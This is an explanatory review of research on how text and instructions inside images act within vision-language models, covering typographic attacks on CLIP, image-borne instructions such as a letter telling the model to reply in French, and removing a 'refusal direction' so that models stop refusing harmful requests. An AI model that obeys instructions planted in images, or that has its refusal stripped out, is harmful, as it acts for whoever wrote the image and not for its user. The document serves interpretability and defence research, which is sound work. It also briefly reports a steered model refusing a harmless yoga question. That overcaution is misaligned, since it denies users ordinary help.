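# Where instructions in images take effect inside vision-language models

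## How does an image reach the language model?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, add up invoices and navigate web pages from screenshots. An image supplies material for the answer, but it can also act as an instruction. An image-borne instruction is any image content, readable or not, that steers what the model does.

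An image can influence a model's output in three ways. The first is through rendered text, which is words given to the model as pixels, such as a street sign, a line in a scanned letter, or a typed request saved as a picture. (Typed text is words given as text tokens.) The second is through an adversarial image, whose pixels someone has optimised to change the model's output and which need not contain readable words. The third is through the mere presence of an image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that attaching an empty white canvas to requests that never mention a picture changed how often most of the tested models refused.

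All of this influence travels one route, from pixels through two smaller networks into the layers of a language model.

### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model computes on vectors, which are lists of thousands of numbers. A tokenizer splits typed text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a table assigns each token a vector. An image must therefore also be converted into vectors of the same length before the model can process it.

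A user might submit a photograph of a shop door with a sign reading CLOSED and type the question, "Can I go in now?" The vision encoder processes the photograph first, cutting it into a grid of small patches and outputting a sequence of vectors, roughly one per patch. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for the door handle may carry something about the sign beside it. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) swapped such vectors between two versions of the same picture. They warn that vectors from inside an object's outline can contain information from outside it.

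A small network called the projector then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space, producing the visual tokens. Much of the research in this area uses Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba. In these models, the projector is a two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

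Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the joining step compactly. If the encoder produces the vectors v₁ … vₙ and the typed text has the embeddings e₁ … eₘ, the language model receives the single sequence

proj(v₁), …, proj(vₙ), e₁, …, eₘ

and the same weights process all of it. The picture usually takes up far more of this sequence than the question does. For a canvas of 1024 by 768 pixels, Zhang and colleagues counted 770 image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, 1,040 in Kimi-VL and 3,331 in InternVL3.5-8B.

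It is a little surprising that this works, since the language model learned from text. Alibaba's team first trained only the projector, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, and then trained all three together. Krojer and colleagues paired three encoders with three language models and trained only the projector, using captioned pictures. These combinations still produced usable descriptions, which an automatic judge scored 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for the ready-made Qwen2-VL.

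Krojer and colleagues then compared visual tokens with the language model's own representations of words. They ran about three million captions through each language model, stored the vectors that the words produced at several layers, and found the stored vectors nearest to each visual token. Across 15 vision-language models and all the layers examined, 68% of visual tokens had a neighbour that a judge model accepted as a description of the image. Older methods, which compare visual tokens with the model's vocabulary without sentence context, had put the figure at 24% to 32%. Visual tokens at the language model's input most resembled word vectors from its middle layers, where the model has already processed words in the context of a sentence. In one example with rendered text, the nearest neighbours were the printed words. So a printed word can be identifiable from the visual tokens at an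 early stage. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether this information affects what the model goes on to write, and the difference between information being present in the vectors and the model using it comes up throughout the subject.

### Layers, hidden states and the left-to-right mask

The language model is a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-VL-8B. After each layer the model holds one vector for each token, the token's hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream, because a layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. In the notation of a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, simplified slightly, each layer makes two additions:

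h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. Each position has a query, and every position it can attend to has a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much of the value is passed along. In the shop example, the tokens of "Can I go in now?" might attend strongly to the visual tokens covering the sign, and whatever those tokens carry about the word CLOSED then enters the question's hidden states. Attention and the MLP both add their outputs to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any layer equals the input vector plus everything the earlier layers added. Researchers can therefore subtract one contribution and see how the output changes.

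An attention mask in these models lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The order of image and text therefore determines which can affect the other. If the image comes first, the model processes the request with the image in context, but the visual tokens are the same whatever the user asks. If the request comes first, the image cannot affect how the model processes it. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the hidden states at the words of the request are then identical with and without the image, at every layer. The image can affect only its own tokens, the formatting tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's, and the answer. So if an image placed after the request changes whether the model refuses, the reason cannot be that the model processed the words of the request differently.

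The model produces its answer one token at a time, from the final hidden state at the last position. Anything that influences the first token of the answer must therefore reach that position by the final layer. Many of the measurements in this field are taken at that position. Since models differ in their number of layers, it is convenient to describe a layer by its depth, as a percentage of the total. For example, layer 18 of 36 is at 50% depth.

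### Three ways of joining vision to language

In the simplest design, all visual tokens enter the language model at the first layer, alongside the text tokens, and every layer updates both kinds of token alike. Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5 work this way.

Some models add image features to the hidden states inside the language model as well as at its input. *DeepStack* (2024) gave the language model a coarse view of the whole picture at the input, then added finer views, from higher-resolution crops, to the hidden states a few layers up. This doesn't lengthen the sequence, because the extra vectors are added at positions the image already occupies. Qwen3-VL uses the same method with different features. It takes features from three depths of the vision encoder, passes each set through its own projector, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language layers. This gives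 the language model both the edges and textures from early encoder layers and features closer to objects from late ones.

Cross-attention keeps the image out of the sequence. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) added new layers between the layers of a frozen language model. In each new layer, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image, which a resampling network reduces to 64 visual tokens. A gate multiplies the new layer's output by tanh(α), and α starts at zero, so the language model behaves exactly as it did before when training begins. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) explain that, unlike with insertion, the image vectors never pass through the language model's own layers. Those layers therefore do not refine them, and each cross-attention layer attends to the same vectors. A cross-attention model also has no hidden states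 at image positions to inspect.

Insertion has become the dominant design. Few cross-attention models have been published, and they lag behind on documents and charts, which require reading. However, when Böhle and colleagues trained both designs in the same way, they found a gap of only a few percent on most benchmarks. Research on how instructions in images act inside models has therefore studied inserted tokens, with or without DeepStack, and its findings may not apply to cross-attention.

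The experiment by Du and colleagues gives reason for care in explaining a model's behaviour by its wiring. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) offers such an explanation when it attributes to DeepStack the different depths at which printed words become usable in Qwen3-VL and in single-entry models. Du and colleagues recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, sent the original to the first entrance and the recoloured version to the later ones, or the reverse, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the later entrances received the blue object, and 5% changed when only the first did. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, 65% to 74% of answers changed when only the first entrance received the blue object, and none changed when only the later ones did.

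The later entrances of Qwen3-VL also affected its answers. Du and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on striped shapes, with conflicting features at the later entrances. Those features switched 20% of answers when the first entrance had a sharp image and 81% when that image was mildly blurred, though the blur alone caused no errors. Two models with the same design can therefore rely on opposite entrances, and one model's reliance can shift with image quality.

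### Reading, obeying and refusing

"Takes effect" can mean three things for an instruction in an image. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a scanned letter that contains a one-line instruction to reply in French.

The model reads the line if information about its words reaches the language model in usable form, so that it can answer when asked what the line says. It obeys the line if it writes the summary in French. Here the user wants the model to read the line without obeying it, since the letter is material to summarise and its author has no authority over the assistant. The model would decline a dangerous request typed into the chat. If the same request were printed in the letter in place of the line, whether the features inside the model that produce refusal respond in the same way would be a separate question from whether the model read the request and whether it would have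 complied.

Any of these events can happen without the others. A blank image can change how often a model refuses, even though it contains nothing to read. A model can also transcribe a harmful request correctly and then answer it.

The usual behavioural measure is attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. A low rate does not show whether the model failed to read the words, read them but treated them as just part of the image, or understood the request and refused. These cases call for different defences, and a weak model can look safe only because it reads badly.

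Zhang and colleagues build on earlier work on text models, which found one signal for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a separate signal for refusal at the end of the whole input. How well a model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests is also different from its refusal threshold, which is how risky a request must seem before the model refuses it. Lowering the threshold makes a model refuse more requests of both kinds without making it better at recognising harm.

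### What the measuring tools can prove

The easiest tool to apply is the linear probe. Researchers record a layer's hidden states for many inputs, some with a property (such as printed words in the image) and some without, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses.

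A probe can decode information accurately without finding a direction that works for intervention. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes on a toy transformer decoded their target but picked out directions that failed when researchers intervened on them, even with exhaustive data. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example from full-sized models that handle images. Probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both Chameleon-7B and the image-understanding path of BAGEL. In Chameleon, changing the hidden state along a single direction had the expected effect. In BAGEL, neither a single direction nor a whole subspace gave a selective effect, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

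Probes for harm may also learn the wrong property. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to spot malicious requests from the hidden states of Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model. One scored 99.6% on requests from the collection it was trained on but 29.5% on malicious requests from another collection, HarmBench. It had probably learned the phrasing of its training dataset. When a study reports that a model "detects harm" in an image because a probe can, it matters a good deal whether the probe was tested on images from a collection it wasn't trained on.

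Researchers can show that behaviour depends on part of a model only by changing that part. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Activation patching, which is more precise, copies internal values from one run of the model into another. For the shop door, one run could use the original photograph and the other the same photograph with the sign painted out.

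Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying from the intact run into the damaged one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from the damaged run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can disagree. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, but damaging A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the output back, but damaging A alone doesn't break it.

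Two of their warnings apply to claims about location. First, an ablated component can look much less important than it is, because a normally inactive component may compensate for its loss. In one study, such backups made up about 70% of the lost contribution. Second, when a patch at a late layer restores the behaviour, the relevant computation may have happened earlier, because the patched value already contains everything the intact run computed below that layer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) goes further and argues that a successful patch identifies one way to control the behaviour, perhaps among several, and that calling it the mechanism implies it is necessary and unique, which the experiment has not established.

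Attention knockout tests a route for information, rather than a component, by preventing chosen tokens from attending to others. Zhang and colleagues blocked every position after the image from attending to the image's tokens, at every layer, while leaving those tokens in the sequence. If the image's effect vanishes, it travelled by that route. This inference is clear only when the image follows the request. When the image comes first, the blocked positions include the request, so the test cannot separate a change in how the model processes the request from an effect on the final positions alone. Blocking attention can also disturb the model by itself, and Zhang and colleagues say that they have no control that separates this disturbance from the effect of tokens sitting at shifted positions.

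In steering, researchers add a vector to the model's hidden state and check whether its behaviour changes, preferably using a random vector of the same size as a control. A positive result shows that changing the hidden state in this way is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the model may ordinarily produce it in another way.

### The refusal direction

The best-known vector for steering comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models that take only text. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the hidden states of each group at a given layer and position. The refusal direction is the difference of the two means:

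r = mean(h on harmful instructions) − mean(h on harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate for each layer at each formatting token after the instruction. They kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation instructions. Removing it had to suppress refusal, adding it had to cause refusal, and neither could change other behaviour much.

The two groups compared here are harmful and harmless instructions. Other researchers compare requests the model refused with requests it answered. The choice makes little difference for typed text, since these chat models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions, but it could make a large difference for images. If a model answers a harmful request because it arrived as a picture, that request belongs to the harmful group under the first definition and the answered group under the second.

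To test whether refusal depends on the direction, one projects it out of the hidden state. Scale r to length 1, then compute

h_new = h − (r · h) r

The dot product r · h measures how much of h lies along r, and the formula subtracts that much. For example, if a hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 3), and the unit direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. The part of h along r is 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88), and subtracting it leaves (−0.16, 0.12). The dot product of this result with r is −0.096 + 0.096 = 0, so nothing along r remains. The subtraction removes almost all of h in this example because h happens to point almost exactly along r. A hidden state in Qwen3-VL-8B has 4,096 numbers, and projecting out one direction leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged. Steinberg and Gal use the same formula, with several directions at once, to remove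 a model's ability to read printed text.

Arditi and colleagues applied the projection at every layer and every position, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. Adding r at a single layer made models refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying the information could be dangerous. The direction therefore passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency for typed text, which made it the natural thing to look for when an image changes refusal. Experiments are still needed to show whether a direction found on typed text responds to images at all.

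Later work casts doubt on the word "single" in their title. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way a model represents it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way, though the manner of refusing varied. Projecting out the safety direction made safety refusals fall sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in categories unrelated to safety.

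## Where does the vision encoder recognise printed words?

The vision encoder is the first network that could distinguish a printed word from other patterns of pixels. Most research on this step concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, and OpenCLIP, a family of open reproductions. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder or a close relative, although CLIP itself does not generate text.

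CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and each reduces its input to one vector. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes it along with a list of typed labels, such as "cat" and "goose", and picks the label whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

A word printed in a photograph can make a vision encoder classify the image by the word instead of the object, which researchers call a typographic attack. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cat that CLIP labels a goose once the word "Goose" appears on the picture. They also found that five OpenCLIP encoders chose the written word for 41% to 53% of photographs of everyday objects with the wrong name on a sticky note.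 Most experiments add the words with software, which seems to be a fair substitute, since *SCAM* (2025) found such synthetic attacks as effective as real ones.

### Why captions teach an encoder to read

CLIP learns to read as a by-product of training on captions that repeat the text printed in the image, such as a book cover captioned with the book's title. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text detector over the nearly two billion images of LAION-2B, a public collection used to train OpenCLIP models, and found text in 54.6% of them. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in print in the paired image, or 30% if near-matches count. When a caption repeats the printed text, an encoder can match it to the image by recognising the words and nothing else in the picture.

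Lin and colleagues tested whether CLIP relies on text printed in images by erasing it. The average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297, but only to 0.326 when they erased similar areas at random places. They also trained new models on pairs chosen because the caption repeated the printed text. These models became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability on ordinary image tasks. LAION-2B includes only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as a good match, so a model that could already read helped choose the training data for later models.

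CLIP models learn to read suddenly and late in training. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) saved CLIP models at 32 points during training and tested whether each could match captions rendered as images to the same captions as typed text. Object recognition improved steadily from the start, but reading improved sharply only after about 200 million training samples. Eventually the models matched more than 70% of the rendered captions to the typed text. They matched fewer than 10% to a photograph of the scene described, or about 20% with a larger encoder.

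Park and colleagues suspect that the models match letter patterns without understanding the whole caption. The gap may overstate this weakness, because CLIP is not trained to compare one image with another. In any case, a typographic attack needs only the easier ability, which is placing the picture near the typed word "goose". The text encoder already places that word near pictures of geese.

### How word information reaches the class token

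CLIP's image encoder is a stack of attention and MLP blocks, much like a language model. It processes the image patches along with an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches and becomes the vector for the whole image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how information about printed words reaches this token. They pasted a wrong category name at a random place on photographs from 100 categories, then trained two linear probes at every layer of five OpenCLIP encoders, one to predict the object and one to predict the pasted word.

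Object information built up gradually over the layers. Word information stayed low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half, and the word probe was more than 99% accurate at the final layer of every encoder. Attention blocks consistently raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues conclude that attention adds information to the class token and that MLPs compress or discard it. Their conclusion about MLPs is weaker, because a linear probe cannot distinguish discarded information from information that the MLP has made less accessible.

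The probes also examined only the class token, so the sharp rise shows when word information reaches that token. The patches covering the word may have held this information for several layers by then.

Each attention block contains several heads, which are separate attention operations running in parallel. To find the heads that carry the word, Hufe and colleagues placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention went to it:

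T = sum over images of (attention from the class token to text patches ÷ attention from the class token to all patches)

For each image, a head's score rises by the fraction of the class token's attention that goes to text, leaving out the attention it gives itself. If a head directs 0.6 of that attention back to the class token, 0.3 to the text and 0.1 to the rest of the picture, the image adds 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 to the score. In ViT-B, the smallest encoder, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the encoder. The word probe's accuracy climbed only after the layers containing these heads.

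Hufe and colleagues then went down the ranking to choose which heads to ablate. They added a head to the set if removing its contribution to the class token made the encoder better at naming objects despite misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on clean photographs had dropped by one percentage point, and the resulting sets are small.

| Encoder | Heads ablated | Objects named correctly despite a misleading word | Objects named correctly in clean photographs | Printed words identified from a list |
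|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The gains ranged from 9 to 31 points on photographs of real handwritten notes. The method also worked on a melanoma classifier built on CLIP. Misleading labels had cut its accuracy on one collection of skin images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablation raised it back to 81.4%.

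A further experiment kept the heads but changed their attention. Making the class token attend more to itself in these heads reduced the printed word's influence on the label, and making it attend more to the patches increased that influence. This is good evidence that the heads carry information about printed words into the class token. Other parts of the encoder must also do so, since encoders with these heads ablated still identified a quarter to a half of the printed words.

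A much cruder defence, finding the text with ordinary recognition software and blurring it, gave higher accuracy than the ablation on the attacked photographs for all five encoders. However, blurring has to run on every image, and it provides no information about the encoder.

### Shape or meaning?

A probe can identify a pasted word without detecting its meaning. Hufe and colleagues used 100 category names in three fonts, so a probe could learn each word's appearance. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) separated appearance from meaning by comparing synonyms, which look different but share a meaning, with paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning. In most layers, the models they studied handled words as visual texture. Accuracy on meaning improved in the later layers, but mostly because the models got better at telling spellings apart. Words were clearly separated by meaning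 only in the final block.

This result is compatible with *Dyslexify*, where word information rises sharply from the middle of the encoder onwards. *Dyslexify* concerns which word is present, while this result concerns what the word means. An encoder could pass information about the shape of "goose" to the class token at 60% depth and represent the word similarly to "gander" only at the end.

The two papers disagree about how accuracy relates to intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. Wang and Ma found that accuracy rose in the later layers as this number fell. Hufe and colleagues found that accuracy and dimension rose together after attention blocks and fell together after MLPs. However, their pattern was clearest in layers 3 to 7 of ViT-B, and ViT-B's last attention block sharply reduced the dimension. The disagreement may therefore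 come from looking at different parts of the encoder.

### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled photographs to decide which heads to keep in the set. Their ranking also relies on attention alone, and a head can attend to a text patch without passing on anything about the word. The method of Liu and colleagues addresses both problems by testing what the head transmits. They draw random directions in the space of a head's output and compute, for each patch j,

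attribution = aⱼ (vⱼ − v̄)

where aⱼ is the attention the patch receives, vⱼ is how far its value vector points along the direction, and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of v over all patches. The result is large only if the head attends to the patch and the patch pushes the output along that direction more than average. Heads whose positive attributions fall mainly on pasted text count as typographic. The search covers the last 20% of layers, uses 1,280 unlabelled images, and takes less than a minute on one processor for each encoder.

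Liu and colleagues suppressed these heads by redirecting all of the class token's attention back to itself. Before suppression, the five encoders chose the printed word 31% to 37% of the time on photographs with realistic added text, such as neon signs and billboards. Suppression reduced this to between 7% and 13%, and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by less than one point.

A second paper from the same group, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), replaces the random directions with features learned separately for each head. It ranks heads by how closely the images that most activate each feature resemble one another. A feature for Siamese cats responds to pictures that look alike, whereas a feature for lettering responds to product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have only print in common. The method suppresses heads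 dominated by features like the lettering one, and it doesn't require labelling images or adding text to them.

This raised the five encoders' average object accuracy on one set of sticky-note photographs from 45.6% to 82.4%. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by one point on average and by 3.3 points in the worst case, ViT-bigG. When Liu and colleagues suppressed a head only on images where its output was unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images, the average drop on clean photographs shrank to 0.2 points, and sticky-note accuracy was 76.8%.

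They also suppressed 20 random sets of the same number of heads in each encoder. Depending on the encoder, this changed accuracy on attacked photographs by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, and it reduced clean accuracy far more than suppressing the chosen heads did. The chosen heads beat even the best random set in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

These methods select a different set of heads from the one *Dyslexify* ablates. Liu and colleagues choose heads from the last fifth of the encoder, but the highest-scoring head in ViT-B under Hufe and colleagues' measure is much earlier, in layer 6 of 12. Word information apparently passes through more than one stage before reaching the class token, and an intervention can interrupt it at an earlier or a later stage.

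Another of their tests supports Wang and Ma's account of words as texture. When they replaced the pasted words with scrambled letter shapes, the attribution score ranked the heads in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H. The heads therefore respond to how writing looks, whether or not it spells anything. In ViT-B, even a plain or blank border produced a moderately useful ranking, so some of the "typographic" heads in that small encoder may respond to borders in general.

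### Encoders inside full models

*Dyslexify* blocks only what the attention heads write to the class token, which many full vision-language models don't have. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that word information can still reach a full model through the patches.

Liu and colleagues therefore set the output of the selected heads to zero at every patch in the encoders of Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about objects in pictures containing misleading words. Gemma-3 12B answered 94.6% correctly on clean pictures and 49.9% on the easiest attacked set. Zeroing the heads raised the attacked score to 52.3%. Qwen3-VL 8B's score rose from 74.1% to 75.8%, and InternVL3.5 8B's barely changed. In CLIP, similar interventions had recovered most of the accuracy lost to printed words.

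Even the small gain in Gemma-3 depended little on which heads were ablated. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers helped as much on the easy and medium questions, and ablating the selected heads helped more only on the hardest ones (46.9% against 46.0%). That comparison used a single random set of heads.

Changing late heads cannot alter the features that Qwen3-VL takes from earlier in its encoder. This could make the intervention weaker in that model, but Qwen3-VL benefited from it and InternVL3.5, which has a single entry point for image features, did not. A likelier explanation for the mixed results is that patches covering a word already contain its letters. CLIP needs particular heads to move that information into the class token, but a language model can attend to the patches directly.

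The language model also does some of the reading itself. Steinberg and Gal trace how printed words enter its layers, and Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, describe attention heads specialised for reading in full models. *SCAM* found that full models are especially vulnerable to misleading printed text when their vision encoder is, but that a larger language model reduces this vulnerability while improving the understanding of printed text. Suppressing heads in the encoder cannot do both, because it makes the model less easily misled by making it worse at reading.

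## Where does text read from an image enter the language model?

Visual tokens enter the language model at its first layers, and the tokens covering a printed word carry information about its letters. It is less clear at what depth the model's answer starts to depend on that information. Researchers have removed the information from the hidden states at one layer after another, ablated the attention heads that retrieve words from the image, and swapped or deleted visual tokens at chosen layers. The depths they report range from the second layer to the last few, partly because these experiments interrupt different steps of reading.

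### Removing text from the hidden states

Steinberg and Gal looked for the layer at which optical character recognition (OCR), the reading of text in images, begins to affect a model's answers. They used EgoTextVQA, a collection of first-person photographs with text on signs, labels and screens. For each photograph, they made a copy in which an inpainting program replaced the text with plausible background.

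They ran both versions through the model and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other at every layer:

Δh = h(original) − h(text painted over)

If the two pictures differ only in their text, Δh is what the text adds to the hidden states at that layer. They computed these differences for 315 photographs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They projected between 1 and 10 of these directions, or components, out of the hidden state, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

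Steinberg and Gal asked the model about the text in a separate set of photographs, applying the removal at a different layer or block of layers each time. They interpret a sharp fall in accuracy as evidence that the text passes through a bottleneck at those layers before the model answers.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy fell most at layer 18 of 36, by 69.6 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B was most sensitive at layer 17 of 36, where accuracy fell from 92.0% to 42.3%. The most sensitive layers came much earlier in InternVL3.5-4B (layer 2 of 36, a fall of 75.3 points) and Phi-4-multimodal (layer 8 of 32, a fall of 44.3 points). Steinberg and Gal conclude that text becomes usable about halfway through the layers of DeepStack models, and in the early layers of models where all visual tokens enter at once.

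Inpainting can leave traces, and the method might pick up those traces instead of the text. The researchers tested this by painting over random boxes that matched the text regions in number, size and shape. Removing the directions learned from these pairs lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 points. When the text was hidden with a different inpainting program or a simple blur, removing the learned directions lowered accuracy by about as much as in the original experiment. This is strong evidence that the original directions come from the text.

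There were also few text directions. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first component accounted for 72.9% of the variance in the differences, compared with 12.3% for the random boxes. Removing it across layers 16 to 20 cut reading by 86.1 points. A single number can hardly distinguish thousands of words, so the first component probably encodes something common to printed text, such as whether a patch contains writing. That would explain why removing directions learned on these photographs also reduced reading on two other collections, OCRBench and the infographics of InfoVQA.

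### The sensitive depth moves with the dataset

The main finding about architecture is less well supported on those two collections. For each model and collection, the table gives the largest fall in reading accuracy and the depth at which it occurred.

| Model | EgoTextVQA photographs | OCRBench | InfoVQA infographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.6 points at 50% | 30.8 points at 83% | 22.0 points at 11% |
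| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.4 points at 93% | 20.0 points at 93% | 72.0 points at 93% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 44.3 points at 25% | 4.0 points at 3% | 18.0 points at 31% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.3 points at 6% | 69.0 points at 6% | 29.0 points at 49% |

Only one of the six Qwen results here is near half depth. In the 4B model, the most sensitive layer moves from 18 to 30 to 4 across the three collections. The 2B model has the same DeepStack design, but its largest fall came at layer 26 of 28 on all three. Steinberg and Gal describe this as a secondary late peak, after a broad sensitive region in layers 8 to 15, and suggest that the model is preparing the decoded text for output. They attribute the 4B model's shifts to differences between scene text and documents. They also note that they learned the directions on EgoTextVQA alone, so a peak on another collection may partly reflect how well those directions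 fit it. Under either explanation, the model's design does not determine which layer is most sensitive. A later paper, *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), nevertheless repeats the headline contrast between middle layers in Qwen3-VL and early layers in Phi-4 and InternVL.

The results for InternVL3.5-4B are a more serious problem. Removing one component at layer 2 cut reading by 68.0 points, but it also cut accuracy on a test of spatial reasoning from 69.2% to 25.0%, and on general questions about photographs from 64.0% to 42.0%. Removing five components at layers 19 to 22 cut reading by 73.2 points and left the other skills almost intact, with 65.5% on spatial reasoning, 65.0% on general questions, and counting within a point of normal. Steinberg and Gal list this late removal among their controls and place the bottleneck at layers 2 and 3. But the late removal affects reading selectively,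 while the early one seems to damage the model's vision as a whole.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five components cut reading by 13.4 points at layer 16, 53.6 at layer 17, 72.7 at layer 18 and 27.3 at layer 19. Later layers depend entirely on the hidden states that leave layer 16, so if the model could still read after the removal at layer 16, text information must have survived in other directions. A peak in this experiment may therefore mark the layer where a few directions capture the text especially well, not necessarily the layer where the model starts to use it.

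Removing more did not always do more damage, either. Removing five components at layer 18 alone lowered the score by 72.7 points, but the same removal at layers 17, 18 and 19 together lowered it by 56.2. We would not expect this if the removal simply blocked a channel carrying the text.

The removal also acts on every token, in both the input and the answer. To answer "What does the sign say?", the model has to represent the word EXIT at the position where it is about to write it. If that representation shares directions with the visual tokens covering the sign, the removal could stop the model from writing a word it had read. The peak at layer 26 of 28 in the 2B model suggests this may be happening. Neither the random-box control nor good counting scores can rule it out, because the directions could come from text and still be used for both reading and writing, and a model can give a number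 without writing any word from the image. Restricting the removal to the visual tokens would help separate the two effects, as would asking the model to repeat a typed word while the removal is active.

Steinberg and Gal also report that removing text improved counting in Qwen3-VL-4B by up to 6.9 points, and suggest that text competes with other visual information for space in the hidden state. This evidence is weak. The gain from the same removal at layer 19 works out to 4.8 points from one of their tables but is listed as 0.2 in another, and one larger removal lowered counting accuracy by 18.5 points.

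### Attention heads that fetch printed words

Some attention heads must carry the printed word from the visual tokens to the position where the model outputs it. Earlier work on text models identified retrieval heads, which copy words from a long document into the answer. When the model outputs a word, a retrieval head attends most strongly to the same word in the document. Baek and colleagues suspected that reading from images relies on a separate class of heads.

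They hid a passkey or a short sentence in a long text, rendered the text as 2 to 12 images, and asked the model for the hidden item. They also worked out which image patches overlapped the answer. A head gets credit for an answer token if the model writes it correctly while the head's strongest attention falls on one of these patches:

OCR score = answer tokens credited to the head ÷ all answer tokens

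Suppose the passkey is 1234, with one token per digit. A head that attends most strongly to the image patches showing the passkey for three of the four digits scores 0.75. Baek and colleagues ran 1,200 such tests and classed a head as an OCR head if it scored above 0.1 in at least 10% of them and its average score was above 0.1.

To test whether these heads matter, they masked the highest-scoring ones while the model answered questions about scanned documents (DocVQA) and typed passages (Natural Questions). The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

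| Model and material | No masking | 20 OCR heads masked | 20 retrieval heads masked | 20 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, scanned documents | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, typed passages | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, scanned documents | 39.1 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, typed passages | 58.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 57.6 |

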